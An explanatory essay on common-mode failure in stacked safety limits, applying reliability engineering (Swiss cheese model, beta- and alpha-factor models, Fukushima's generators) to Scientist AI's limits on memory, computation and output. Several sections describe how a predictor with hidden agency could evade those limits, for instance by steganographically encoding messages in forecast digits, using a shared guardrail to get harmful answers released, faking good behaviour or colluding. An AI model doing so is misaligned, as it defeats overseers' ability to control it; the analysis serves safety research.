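# Common-mode failure when one capability defeats several stacked safety constraints

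## Stacked limits and the assumption that they fail independently

Some designs for safe artificial intelligence put several limits on one system, in the hope that if one fails the others will hold. For example, a system that estimates probabilities might keep no memory between queries, have a fixed amount of computation for each query, and be allowed to return only one number, a probability. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, describes similar limits in Scientist AI, a design for an AI that explains and predicts without pursuing goals. The usual case for stacking limits assumes that they fail independently, meaning that the failure of one does not make the failure of another more likely. In a common-mode failure, one cause defeats several protections in the same way. With AI, that cause could be an ability of the system itself.

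The predictor is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers that training adjusts until the outputs fit the data. One run from input to output is called a forward pass, and the amount of arithmetic in it depends on the size of the network and the length of the input. Chatbots run on language models, which write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each token takes a forward pass and then becomes part of the next input, so a long answer lets the model do more computation and record intermediate steps. The predictor can do neither because it makes one pass and returns one number.

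The limits guard against hidden agency, which is goal-directed behaviour in a system built only to predict. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) call it implicit agency in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* and suggest two sources for it. A network that learns to imitate human writing may pick up human drives, and later training that rewards answers for pleasing an evaluator favours answers that steer people.

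If a goal of this kind did form, the memory limit would prevent the network from carrying a plan from one query to the next or finding out what people did with its last answer. The computation limit would leave it little room to work out a long plan within a query. The output limit would take away most ways of acting. A probability rounded to two decimal places has 101 possible values, which is less than seven bits, too few to encode a computer virus or a persuasive letter. The network would still have some influence because, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* points out, people act on the answers they get.

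Steganography, the hiding of a message inside content that looks ordinary, could alone get the predictor around all three limits if its old answers reach it again, perhaps because a user pastes a table of past forecasts into a new query. A network skilled at steganography could adjust the last digit of each forecast to encode a message for a later query. The digits would carry extra information past the output limit, serve as memory between queries, and let a calculation too long for one forward pass continue over a hundred of them. The network would still formally comply with every limit, because it would store nothing itself, make one pass per query and return one number.

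Engineers use the broader term common-cause failure when two or more protections fail because of one shared cause. In the forum post *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, OscarD (2025) describes a building whose alarms, cameras and digital locks all draw on a single power supply. A power cut might silence an alarm and leave a door unlocked, which would be a common-cause failure with two different effects. If the cut silenced two alarms, the failure would also be common-mode, because both would have failed in the same way. Many authors use the two terms interchangeably.

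### The Swiss cheese model

In the best-known picture of stacked protections, the psychologist James Reason compared the defences of a hazardous technology to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving (Reason, 2000, *Human error*). A hole in one slice normally does no harm. An accident happens when the holes in many slices briefly line up and let the hazard through. Some holes are active failures, the slips and rule violations of people on the spot. Others are latent conditions, weaknesses that designers and managers built in long before the accident.

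Larouzee and Le Coze (2020), in *Good and bad reasons*, traced the image to three people. In 1987, while Reason was struggling with a book on error, the nuclear engineer John Wreathall drew a row of overlapping planes on a paper napkin in a pub, and Reason added the holes. The planes came from defence in depth, the nuclear industry's practice of placing several protections between a hazard and the harm it could do. Rob Lee, an Australian air safety investigator, proposed depicting the planes as slices of cheese in the early 1990s. Reason adopted the idea in 2000 for an audience of doctors, who were less familiar with this kind of analysis than people in aviation or nuclear power.

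AHRQ's *Swiss Cheese Model*, a glossary entry from a US health agency, uses the example of surgery on the wrong part of the body. One safeguard is a convention for marking left and right on X-rays. In another, the surgeon signs the correct site when first meeting the patient, and in a third, operating room staff check that mark against the medical record. An error in the record could defeat both of the last two safeguards, even though all three look like separate chances to catch a mistake. If the record lists the wrong knee, the surgeon could rely on it and sign that knee, and the staff would then find that the mark matches the record.

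People disagree about how far the Swiss cheese model depends on chance. Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, took it to stress randomness as opposed to deliberate action. But one of Reason's own examples is Chernobyl, where it took no coincidence to line up the holes, because the operators switched off one safety system after another. Not everyone takes the model as advice to add layers, either. Perneger surveyed 85 people, most of them in health care quality, who said they knew the model well. When asked how to make care safer in terms of the metaphor, 89% endorsed plugging a hole and only 32% endorsed adding a slice.

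### What the multiplication rule assumes

Readers infer a multiplication rule from the picture, though Reason's article doesn't multiply any probabilities. If three limits fail independently, each one time in ten, all three fail together one time in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001). *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) applies the same rule to methods for making AI safe. Ten independent methods that each fail one time in ten would all fail together once in ten billion, far less often than a single method that fails one time in a hundred.

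For three limits A, B and C, the formula that always holds is

P(all fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A has failed) × P(C fails, given that A and B have failed).

The short rule replaces the two conditional probabilities with P(B fails) and P(C fails). This is correct only if A's failure doesn't change the probability that B fails, and the failure of both A and B doesn't change the probability that C fails. These conditions clearly don't hold in the steganography example. An observer who learns that the network has smuggled a message through the output limit should think it much more likely that the network has also got around the memory limit.

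The rule also assumes that harm occurs only if every limit fails, a condition that is easier to overlook. Dung and Mai stipulate that each method should be enough for safety by itself. Limits on memory, computation and output may not meet that standard. A network with no memory but unlimited output could do damage in a single answer. In the worst case, where the failure of any one limit is enough for harm, three independent limits that each have a 10% chance of failing give a risk of 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, rather than one in a thousand.

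Even when harm does require all the limits to fail, a little dependence can make that much more likely than independence implies. Suppose each limit still fails one time in ten overall, but a tenth of those failures (a fraction nuclear engineers call the beta factor) come from one cause that defeats every limit at once, while the rest remain independent. The table compares this case with full independence and complete dependence.

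| Number of limits | All failures independent | A tenth of failures from a shared cause | All failures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.0107 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.0101 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.0000000001 | 0.0100 | 0.1 |

With three limits, the small shared cause makes joint failure more than ten times as likely as the rule predicts. Adding more limits then barely helps, because the probability of joint failure cannot fall below 0.01, the probability of the shared cause. A designer gains more at that point from finding the shared cause than from adding a fourth limit. The last column shows the case Dung and Mai warn about, in which ten methods protect no better than one.

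Safety researchers have argued over whether the independence assumption belongs to Reason's model or only to careless use of it. Larouzee and Le Coze report the engineer Nancy Leveson's complaint that the model assumes the barriers are independent. Hopkins (2023) defends Reason in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, granting that joint failure would be exceedingly unlikely if the barriers were independent, but arguing that they often are not and that this is no fault of the model. On this account, major accidents happen because barriers that people believed to be in place were missing, often for a small number of organisational reasons, and are seldom coincidences. Hopkins seems right about Reason, because the latent conditions in Reason's model are an obvious source of shared failures. Leveson's complaint still applies to anyone who multiplies the barriers' individual failure probabilities to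 estimate the chance that they all fail.

### An adversary in place of chance

The shared causes described so far, such as a power cut that silences several alarms, are accidental. An intelligent adversary can examine every layer and choose a route through the gaps, causing failures to coincide that almost never would by chance. A long record of independent breakdowns is therefore poor evidence that the layers will fail independently under attack, because nobody was trying to make those breakdowns coincide.

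OscarD takes the objection further, arguing that an attacker with enough ability may get past any number of weak layers with very little extra effort. No number of consumer firewalls and antivirus programs will keep out a state's hackers if they know of flaws in the software that its makers do not. Chris Leong, replying to OscarD's post, compares such a stack to six children lined up in front of a tank.

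In a simple model, each limit has a threshold and holds only against systems whose ability falls below it. If one scale of ability applies to every limit, a system that passes the highest threshold defeats them all. The stack is then exactly as strong as its strongest limit, and removing the others would not weaken it. Under the multiplication rule, by contrast, each added weak limit cuts the risk by the same factor as the last. Which model is closer to the truth depends on whether the limits test the same ability. If the memory limit and the output limit take quite different skills to get past, success at the first is weaker evidence of success at the second. OscarD accepts that uncorrelated layers can be very useful even when each has only a small chance of stopping an attack.

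High capability may be a shared weakness of AI safety methods more widely. Dung and Mai examined seven methods, most of them ways of training a model to behave well, against seven conditions that might defeat them. They found that very high or suddenly rising capability might defeat four of the methods, while the result for Scientist AI was unclear. The analysis is theoretical, and they call it exploratory. It deals mainly with training methods, not hard limits on memory or output, so it shows that one capability can undermine several protections but not that it would undermine these three.

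Testing does not easily settle the matter either. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* compares some current safety methods to a cage built around a bear cub. The cage may hold the cub, but nobody has seen the adult bear. Similarly, if engineers measure a one-in-ten failure rate on today's network, that rate may not hold for the next one, which may be better at exactly what the limit was meant to stop.

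Defenders of layered safety reply that ability does not jump straight from harmless to unstoppable, and that there is a range in between where a system can beat some limits some of the time. Within that range, they argue, imperfect layers still lower the risk, slow an attack and may expose it, so a failed attempt can serve as a warning. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) supports their premise. It expects no single moment at which AI becomes generally capable, describes current systems as an uneven mixture of abilities, and calls for defence in depth.

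The reply is sound, but it holds only for a period, and designers need to know where in the range their system stands. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that it is difficult to tell when a system has crossed a dangerous threshold, because capabilities may interact in ways that researchers do not yet understand. Uneven capabilities can also add to the risk. A system that is mediocre at most things could be very good at steganography, and if all the limits depend on it lacking that one skill, it could defeat them all despite its mediocrity elsewhere.

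### Capability and motive

A capability is something a system can do, whether or not it has a goal that would lead it to do so. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists capabilities that could undermine human control, including evading oversight, persuasion and cyberattack. It separately treats a system's propensity to use them, meaning how often it does so and why. In its assessment, evidence of such capabilities is growing, but the capabilities are not yet sufficient for a loss of control.

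For the predictor, the limits fail together in practice only if the network can defeat them and is also disposed to. Suppose the chance that a network has the skill to defeat its limits is one in ten, and the chance that a network with that skill would use it against them is one in fifty. The joint risk is then one in five hundred. The second figure has to be the chance of a bad disposition given the skill, because the two may not be independent. Dung and Mai raise the possibility that agency emerges naturally, perhaps almost inevitably, in sufficiently capable systems. In that case, skill and disposition would tend to appear together.

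Researchers can work on either factor. The passage about the bear ends with the question of whether to design a better lock or avoid training an AI that would intend to tamper with its cage. Bengio and colleagues mainly choose the second. In training, they never reward the network for what happens after people use its answers, and they call the resulting network disinterested because it has no stake in the outcome.

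Even if that succeeds, the network's capability still matters, because a person could build the network into a larger system and supply the goal. Bengio and colleagues say that their guarantees do not prevent anyone from using the predictor as part of a system that does pursue goals.

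## The limits on memory, computation and output in Scientist AI

Scientist AI is still a research programme. Its designers published the first proposal in 2025 and revised it in March and July 2026. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) say in *The Scientist AI* that LawZero, the nonprofit developing the system, is testing each component at increasing scales. The limits on memory, computation and output are therefore design requirements supported by arguments, and each rests on its own assumptions.

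### The world model and the inference machine

The 2025 design has two parts. A world model generates theories of cause and effect that would explain the observed data, and gives each a probability. An inference machine, the 2025 name for the predictor, uses those theories to answer questions. It takes a question X (including any background the user supplies) and a candidate answer Y, and returns the probability that Y is true given X.

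The world model weighs theories by Bayes' rule:

P(theory given data) ∝ P(theory) × P(data given theory).

The first factor, the prior, favours short theories by halving with every extra bit needed to write the theory down. The second, the likelihood, measures how well the theory predicts the data. Suppose one theory of a new drug implies a 90% chance of liver damage, its rival implies 10%, and their weights are 0.2 and 0.8. The inference machine should return 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. Because it averages over both theories instead of using only the likelier one, the dangerous possibility still affects the estimate.

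Nobody can compute this average over every possible theory, so a neural network learns to approximate it, partly from examples that the world model generates. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* compares the world model to the rules of Go, which fit on a page, and the neural network to the large network needed to play well. The designers want to train this network from scratch in the long term, but as a quicker first step they plan to adapt an existing language model into a guardrail, a program that estimates the harm another AI's proposed action could do and blocks the action if the risk is too high.

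### Three pillars of agency

Scientist AI's designers break agency into three pillars, each a matter of degree. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A bathroom scale can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Goal-directedness is a preference for some outcomes over others, all else being equal, such as a chess program's preference for winning over losing.

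*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that a system could escape human control only if it had all three pillars (intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness), so removing one would deal with most of the risk. The design still restricts both affordances and goal-directedness, while keeping the intelligence that makes the system useful. The paper gives a brief reason: "Redundancy is essential in safety protocols", particularly for something like agency that comes in degrees. A designer who can't be sure of having completely removed one pillar has good reason to weaken a second. By March 2026 the claim was more modest, with Fornasiere and colleagues saying only that removing one pillar "substantially reduces" the risks.

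The three limits act on two of the three pillars. The output limit restricts affordances, while the memory and computing limits work against goal-directedness. The memory limit does so because the designers hold that a system needs a persistent state to keep track of a goal, and the tight computing budget does so by leaving little computation for secret planning.

Scientist AI relies mostly on training to keep the network from acquiring goals. The designers never reward the network for the effects of its answers, and they rewrite the training data to separate facts from claims, a step they call contextualization. For example, instead of stating that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, the data would record that the Flat Earth Society said so in 2025. The network then has to explain why someone made the claim, and gains nothing by repeating it. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*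 presents this as a way to block one source of hidden goals, the imitation of self-preserving or deceptive behaviour in human writing.

### Memory

A fresh instance of the network answers each query, so nothing carries over from earlier queries, and identical queries get identical answers. The network may build up a working state while reading a long question, but it starts from scratch on the next one. A person could still turn the system into an agent by feeding its answers and new observations into later queries. The designers want to avoid this whenever the system is supposed to be non-agentic.

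This limit depends on the query not supplying what the network would otherwise have remembered. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* concedes that a hidden agent could try to work out its situation "through the bits of the question X". Suppose a ministry asks how likely parliament is to renew its contract for the forecasting system, and attaches last month's forecasts and press coverage. The network could learn from that one question that it is in use, who uses it and how people received its earlier answers.

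The designers offer two safeguards. Users can avoid mentioning the AI in the question. Where that is impossible, they can describe an imagined world in which the AI cannot affect events, for example because someone deletes its answer before anyone reads it. The first safeguard depends on people recognising which details reveal the situation. That gets harder as the network gets better at drawing conclusions from small clues, which is the ability the design aims to maximise.

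Starting each instance fresh also does not change the network's weights, the numbers fixed in training that every instance shares. If training had somehow put a goal into the weights, each new instance would have that goal without remembering anything, and all the instances could follow the same policy, such as understating a certain kind of risk, without communicating. The memory limit would still keep the network from tracking its progress and adjusting its plan, but that is less protection than having no persistent goal.

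### Computation

The 2025 design relies on a shortage of computation rather than a fixed limit on it. The network never has enough computation to answer every question exactly, so pursuing a hidden agenda would take resources away from accurate prediction. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* makes two arguments based on this shortage, one about the length of theories and one about the computation needed to use them.

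The argument from length concerns the world model. A theory might explain the data but also contain instructions that serve some goal, a worry the designers trace to the researcher Paul Christiano. These instructions make the theory longer, and its prior probability halves with each added bit, so ten extra bits divide it by 1,024. An elaborate agenda would probably need many more bits, and a hundred would divide the prior by about 10³⁰.

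The data can outweigh these factors. A theory ten bits longer than its rival ends up equally probable if it makes the whole dataset 1,024 times as probable. Over a thousand independent observations, that takes an improvement of only 0.7% on each. The argument therefore works only if the hidden instructions don't improve predictions. The designers expect the instructions to make predictions worse, because tampering with a good theory tends to spoil its fit. But an agenda tied to a part of the theory that does improve predictions could escape much of the penalty. The argument also applies only to theories, and a goal in the weights of the inference machine isn't a theory, so it has no description length for the prior to penalize.

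For the network, the designers rely on limited computation. They give an example from physics. The equations of quantum mechanics apply to every molecule, but solving them for a large one takes too much computation, so a system with limited computation would come to rely on the simpler approximations of chemistry. Similarly, computation used on a long plan to take over would not be available for some prediction, and training would penalise the resulting errors. A theory with a hidden agenda would therefore be penalised for both its length and its lost accuracy.

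The argument that harmful planning would take computation away from accurate answers assumes that planning requires a lot of computation when the model answers, but it need not. In its discussion of agents, the 2025 paper mentions chess networks that propose a move instantly, without exploring lines of play, because they learned a form of implicit planning in training. A harmful policy learned in training could take just as little computation to run. The argument also assumes that training would penalize the loss of accuracy, but a network that used its computation for plotting in one query out of a million would hardly lower its average accuracy.

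Other parts of the design conflict with a tight budget. The designers promise that more computing power will make Scientist AI more accurate and therefore safer. The best defence of the argument that a tight budget discourages plans is that exact inference needs so much computation that even much larger computers would be insufficient. But a plan of fixed difficulty would take up a smaller share of a larger budget, so the budget would discourage it less.

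The designers also worry about answers that come too quickly. They compare a single forward pass to human intuition, which is prone to bias and manipulation. They propose letting the network work through explanations, arguments and proofs before it answers a hard question, which should help it resist inputs crafted to mislead it. The extra reasoning would also give a hidden planner more room to work, so this protection against manipulation would weaken the protection against hidden planning. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* says that more research is needed to understand the threat of hidden agendas.

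### Output

The inference machine returns only a probability, and each properly posed question has one correct probability. The second condition is much stronger. If only the correct probability is acceptable, the network cannot choose its answer for the effect it will have on people, as it still could if any probability were allowed.

The correct value comes from the definition of conditional probability:

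P(Y given X) = P(X and Y) / P(X).

The probability of Y given X is the probability that both are true divided by the probability that X is true. If X cannot be true, both numbers are zero and the answer is undefined. An example is the probability that an insurer will pay, given that a factory burned down on Monday and that the factory has never had a fire. No answer to that question is wrong, so training cannot penalise any answer, and a hidden agent could choose whichever suited it. The designers therefore want to keep contradictory questions away from the network.

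This requirement can conflict with the second safeguard for memory. A question that describes the AI as cut off from the world may contradict what the network has learned about its actual use, in which case the answer is no longer unique. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* acknowledges the problem and suggests asking a second instance of Scientist AI whether releasing the first one's answer would do harm. But if both instances run on the same weights, any hidden goal in one is also in the other, and the check could fail for the same reason as the answer.

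A forecast can also have several correct values if it influences the event. Suppose a widely trusted system forecasts a 5% chance of a run on a bank. Depositors stay calm and no run occurs. If the forecast had been 80%, many would have withdrawn their money, and that forecast would have looked right as well. Asking what would happen if nobody saw the answer removes the choice between the two forecasts, but Fornasiere and colleagues call evaluating such counterfactual questions accurately an open problem.

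Even for an ordinary question, only perfect training would make the network return the single correct value, and the designers accept that a real network will approximate it. If nobody can tell which figure from 0.60 to 0.64 is right, the network can return any of five values to two decimal places. That gives it about 2.3 bits of freedom per answer, which could be enough over many answers to encode a hidden state. The system is also supposed to explain its answers in words, and a paragraph of explanation leaves far more freedom than a number.

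The two pillars provide less redundancy than they appear to, because both depend on training. Training keeps goals from forming and removes the network's freedom to choose its output. If training falls short, both restrictions may weaken together.

### The changes of 2026

The March 2026 version pairs an estimator, which gives only probabilities, with a generator, which proposes hypotheses and arguments. Fornasiere and colleagues allow the generator to produce misleading or even self-serving arguments, because the estimator will judge them and the generator can act only with the estimator's approval. They compare this to proof systems in computer science, in which a limited but trustworthy verifier checks the work of a powerful, untrusted prover. The strict output limit now applies only to the estimator, and the safety of the whole system depends on the estimator being neutral.

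In July, Bengio and colleagues renamed the components the Predictor and the Explainer, and described how they work together. If a user asks how likely a bridge is to fail this year, the Explainer might propose a relevant but unchecked statement, such as "The main crack is deeper than five millimetres." If the Predictor assigns this statement a 30% probability, and puts the chance of failure at 40% if it is true and 2% if it is false, the combined answer is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.134. With many such statements, the system can't go through every combination, so it samples them. It draws "true" or "false" for each statement according to the Predictor's probabilities, estimates the chance of failure given those values, repeats the process and averages the results.

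The procedure loosens two limits. An answer may now involve many forward passes instead of one. And when the statements form a chain, the Predictor judges each one given the truth values drawn from its earlier judgements, so its outputs become its inputs within a single query. This gives it a working memory for as long as the question lasts. In compensation, people can inspect the intermediate steps, which are statements in plain language, and training penalises chains that contradict themselves. Bengio and colleagues expect this to make an agenda harder to hide, though they concede that a network could hold beliefs that are never expressed in words.

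The July version is stricter about memory between queries. It defines the Predictor as stateless, meaning that its output depends only on the current query and that it has "no writable memory that persists across query evaluations". The paper's main theorem, which bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor, does not depend on statelessness, which the paper calls a further mitigation.

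The definition covers only the Predictor. Ordinary software called the Scaffold runs around it, controls what is released, and can keep records. Before releasing an answer, the Scaffold runs a guardrail that compares the chance of a specified harm if the answer is released with the chance if it isn't. The guardrail compares them as log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the chance of harm. If releasing an answer would raise that chance from one in a thousand to two in a thousand, the log-odds would rise by about 0.69, and a guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 would withhold the answer.

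The guardrail judges harm using the context of the query and, "optionally, a history of past deployment queries". The history is useful because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, releases that are acceptable one by one could add up to serious harm. In their example, a chatbot slowly damages its users' mental health over many conversations, and a guardrail that checked one message at a time could easily miss the pattern.

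But the guardrail is also a Predictor, so the history gives a stateless network access to the past. Past questions reveal something about past answers, because people choose their next question based on the last reply. The history might also include the answers. The paper's formal language has a statement for every bit of every released prediction, so a query could legitimately contain an earlier answer in full. The Predictor would still meet the definition of statelessness, since the record would be stored in the Scaffold.

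The system's outputs can also feed back more slowly, through training. Results observed after deployment may enter the dataset for a later training run, labelled like any other observation. The current network gains nothing from influencing them, because its own training data stay fixed, but its successor could learn from text that the current network's answers helped to shape. Contextualization would attribute such text to a source, which makes the successor less likely to take it at face value, but attribution does not reduce the information the text carries.

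The guardrail adds another shared weakness because, in the July analysis, one Predictor both answers the question and estimates the harm of releasing the answer. If the Predictor had learned to get harmful answers released, it could return one and underestimate its danger. *AI Safety* (2026) places Scientist AI inside a larger system with independent verification and operational controls, which would at least put some of the checking outside the network.

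### Seven methods against seven failure modes

Dung and Mai also compare Scientist AI with other approaches. They call a condition a failure mode if it gives a method a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety. They used the literature to argue for each verdict, which they recorded in a matrix of methods and failure modes.

Three of the methods are close to current practice. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training favours answers like those they rate highly. A variant uses ratings from another AI that follows written principles. In weak-to-strong generalization, a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model. The other methods besides Scientist AI are debate, iterated amplification and representation engineering. In debate, two AIs argue before a human judge. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task among weaker AIs,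 and a new model learns from the combined result. Representation engineering alters the patterns inside a network that correspond to concepts such as honesty.

| Failure mode | Scientist AI | Other methods exposed (of six) |
|---|---|---|
| Developers won't bear the cost of safety | Exposed | 1, and 1 unclear |
| AI capability becomes extreme or jumps suddenly | Unclear | 4 |
| Models learn early in training to fake good behaviour | Not exposed | 4 |
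| AI systems collude | Unclear | 3 |
| Training on a narrow task causes broad misbehaviour | Not exposed | 4 |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | Not exposed | 4 |
| Lessons from safety training carry over in dangerous ways | Not exposed | 6 |

Of the 49 verdicts, 27 are failures and three are unclear. The three methods close to current practice overlap most. They share five failure modes, so stacking them adds little protection against those five. Debate and representation engineering share only one, and Dung and Mai recommend research on combining them.

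Scientist AI has the fewest failures of any method. Its one clear failure is that making it safe also makes it less capable. Dung and Mai expect it to be substantially less capable than conventionally trained models for the foreseeable future, which would tempt companies to build something else. They suggest that a publicly funded project might be better placed to accept the lower capability.

Scientist AI's good marks are less independent than they appear, because three of them depend on the system having no agency. It avoids faked good behaviour because only an agent can fake anything, and it avoids dangerous lessons from safety training because it aims to remove agency instead of training an agent to behave. The lack of agency would probably rule out collusion too. If hidden agency did form, Scientist AI could fail on all three at once. A fourth good mark, on narrow training that causes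 broad misbehaviour, depends on the designers training the network from scratch, so it would not apply to the quick first version, which adapts an existing language model.

The matrix also depends heavily on judgement. Dung and Mai mark capability jumps as unclear for Scientist AI in their table but call them a failure mode in the text. They also write that the AIs working on parts of a task in iterated amplification may deceive or collude, but the table marks neither as a failure mode for that method. Following the text in all three cases would raise the number of failures from 27 to 30.

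A verdict of failure could mean a 2% or a 90% chance that the method fails, so nobody can use the matrix to calculate how likely two methods are to fail together.

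## Shared causes of failure in nuclear plants' emergency generators

Unlike Dung and Mai, nuclear engineers have decades of records from which to estimate how often protections fail together. Emergency diesel generators are a useful case because a plant keeps several similar machines for the same job. A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down because radioactive material in the fuel continues to decay, and pumps have to carry that heat away. If the outside power lines fail, the diesel generators power the pumps.

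A single emergency generator isn't reliable enough for a nuclear plant. *Developing a Subset of Staggered Alpha Factor Parameter Estimates* (Degonish, 2026) uses a representative probability of 0.00222, about one in 450, that a US generator fails to start. If failures were independent, two generators would both fail to start about once in 200,000 attempts, and three about once in 90 million.

### Fukushima Daiichi

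At 14:46 on 11 March 2011 an earthquake struck Fukushima Daiichi, a Japanese power station with six reactors and 13 emergency generators. The three operating reactors shut down automatically. The earthquake also cut off all outside power, but *Accident Review*, by the station's operator, TEPCO, reports that the generators started by themselves and cooling continued. The tsunami arrived less than an hour later. *Factors of the Accident*, from Japan's Ministry of the Environment, gives a flood height of 14 to 15 metres on a site about 10 metres above sea level. Every unit except Unit 6 lost all AC power.

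The flood caused a common-cause failure of the generators, with several failure modes. Ten generators were in basements and were cooled by seawater from pumps on the shore, which TEPCO puts at only 4 metres above the site's sea-level datum. The flood could cut off power from any of these generators by reaching the machine, its pump, or the switchgear that carried its power to the plant. The other three generators were air-cooled and needed no pumps. Two of these, at Units 2 and 4, were on the ground floor of another building, but their switchgear was in the basement below, so they could not deliver power once the basement flooded.

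The third air-cooled generator, at Unit 6, kept working. It needed no seawater, stood in a separate building further inland and higher up, and had a working connection to the plant. Neither air cooling nor higher ground alone explains why it kept working, because Units 2 and 4 also had air-cooled generators, and Unit 5, which stood at the same 13 metres as Unit 6 but had only water-cooled generators, lost all its AC power.

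The flood also disabled some of the batteries, a different kind of backup that should have kept the control room's instruments running without any generator. Other batteries ran down, and operators could then no longer monitor or cool the reactors from the control room.

Investigators disagreed about what disabled one of Unit 1's two emergency power systems. A commission of Japan's parliament argued that it could not have been the tsunami, because the system failed a minute or two before the other one. Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority later used newly available recorder data to place the failure between 15:35:59 and 15:36:59. It concluded that floodwater had probably short-circuited contacts in the switchgear and opened the generator's circuit breaker. The dispute matters because an earthquake shakes every generator on a site at once. If the earthquake had disabled this one, the station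 would have had a second shared cause of failure to guard against, and moving the generators to higher ground would not have prevented it.

### Root cause and coupling factor

NUREG/CR-5485, a US guide to modelling shared failures, distinguishes the root cause, which is the basic reason a component fails, from the coupling factor, which is the shared condition that lets the same cause affect other components. At Fukushima Daiichi, the root cause was the flood, and the main coupling factors were the low position of the equipment and the generators' reliance on pumps along the same shore. TEPCO could have reduced this coupling by putting the switchgear upstairs.

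The main coupling factors are design, hardware, maintenance and environment. Generators of the same design share any mistake in it. Hardware couples them if they contain parts from the same faulty batch, or if one crew installed them all in the same wrong way. Maintenance couples them if technicians follow the same bad procedure on every machine. Environment couples them if they stand in the same room or draw in the same dirty water. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses these kinds of similarities to decide which components analysts should treat as a group.

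*CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) sorts shared failures of all kinds of equipment at US plants by coupling factor. Design was the most common factor from 1997 to 2020, followed by maintenance and environment, with hardware far behind. But environment was the most common factor from 2006 to 2020 in complete failures, in which every component in the group failed outright. There were only 21 complete failures from 2007 onwards.

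The root cause of a failure is often hard to find because reports usually give the immediate cause and often leave out the root cause. *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method* (Wishart, Kiper and Beckton, 2026) repeats an example from US guidance in which a pump fails because the air around it is too humid. The humidity is the immediate cause. It came from a steam leak, but the moisture reached the pump's controls only because maintenance staff had not sealed the cabinet properly. If the same staff had left other pumps' cabinets unsealed, those pumps would still be exposed to another leak after this one was repaired.

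### The beta-factor model

The earlier table of stacked limits used the beta-factor model, which dates from 1974. Let Q be the total probability that one generator fails when the plant needs it, and let β, the beta factor, be the share of failures whose cause disables every generator. Each generator then fails on its own with probability (1 − β)Q, and a shared cause disables them all with probability βQ.

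All m generators fail if the shared cause strikes or if each one fails separately. The separate failures are independent, so their probabilities multiply to ((1 − β)Q)^m. Adding the shared cause gives

P(all fail) ≈ ((1 − β)Q)^m + βQ.

The formula is approximate because it counts twice the rare cases in which both things happen.

Suppose each generator fails one time in a hundred (Q = 0.01) and 5% of those failures come from shared causes (β = 0.05). The probability that three generators all fail separately is 0.0095³, or about 0.0000009, and the probability that a shared cause disables all three is 0.0005. The total is about 5 in 10,000, compared with one in a million if all failures were independent.

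| Generators | All failures independent | 5% of failures from a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.000590 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 0.000501 |
| 4 | 0.00000001 | 0.000500 |

With the shared cause, adding a fourth generator cuts the risk by less than 0.2%, whereas it would cut the risk a hundredfold if failures were independent. With three generators, halving β would cut the risk almost in half, to 0.00025.

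The β-factor model assumes that a cause disables either one generator or all of them. This is often too pessimistic for larger groups, where a shared cause may disable only two generators out of four. In *A Systematic Review of β-factor Models in the Quantification of Common Cause*, Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat found 20 versions of the model in 51 studies. They report that the original predicts reliability well for pairs but understates it for systems with more backups, and that engineers developed many of the later versions to correct this.

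### Alpha factors and the US data

The alpha-factor model allows for the cases in between. In a group of m generators, the alpha factor α_k is the fraction of failure events in which exactly k of them fail:

α_k = n_k / (n_1 + n_2 + … + n_m),

where n_k is the number of events that disabled k generators. Suppose records for groups of three contain 100 failure events, of which 97 disabled one generator, two disabled two, and one disabled all three. The alpha factors are then 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01.

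Ma and Kvarfordt estimated these factors for US emergency generators from failures between 2006 and 2020. The last three columns of the table give the share of failure events in which the whole group fails, for groups of different sizes.

| What the generator fails to do | Independent failures | Shared failure events | Both of two | All of three | All of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 153 | 1 | 0.83% | 0.27% | 0.12% |
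| Take up its load and run | 182 | 2 | 0.56% | 0.14% | 0.08% |
| Keep running | 182 | 3 | 1.38% | 0.35% | 0.15% |

The 0.83% figure depends on a single shared failure. That event and about 153 independent ones would, on their own, give an estimate of 0.65%. Ma and Kvarfordt combine this with a prior estimate of about 2%, based on many kinds of equipment between 1997 and 2015, and give the prior as much weight as about 23 failure events. The result is (0.47 + 1) / (22.9 + 154.4), or 0.83%, with a 90% range of about 0.1% to 2.2%.

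For generators that a plant tests one at a time, the probability that a shared cause disables the whole group is α_m × Q. With Degonish's figure for Q, three generators would all fail to start from a shared cause about six times in a million, which is more than 500 times the figure under independence. A fourth generator would cut the risk by more than half, to about 2.7 in a million, whereas the beta formula predicts almost no change.

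This benefit depends partly on an assumption, because the one shared failure to start happened in a group of two generators. To estimate what the same cause would have done to a group of four, the analysts assumed that each extra generator had a 50% chance of failing too. Before 2003 the recommended figure was 85%, which they came to regard as very conservative. The data therefore show that shared failures happen, but are much weaker evidence about whether another generator would have survived them.

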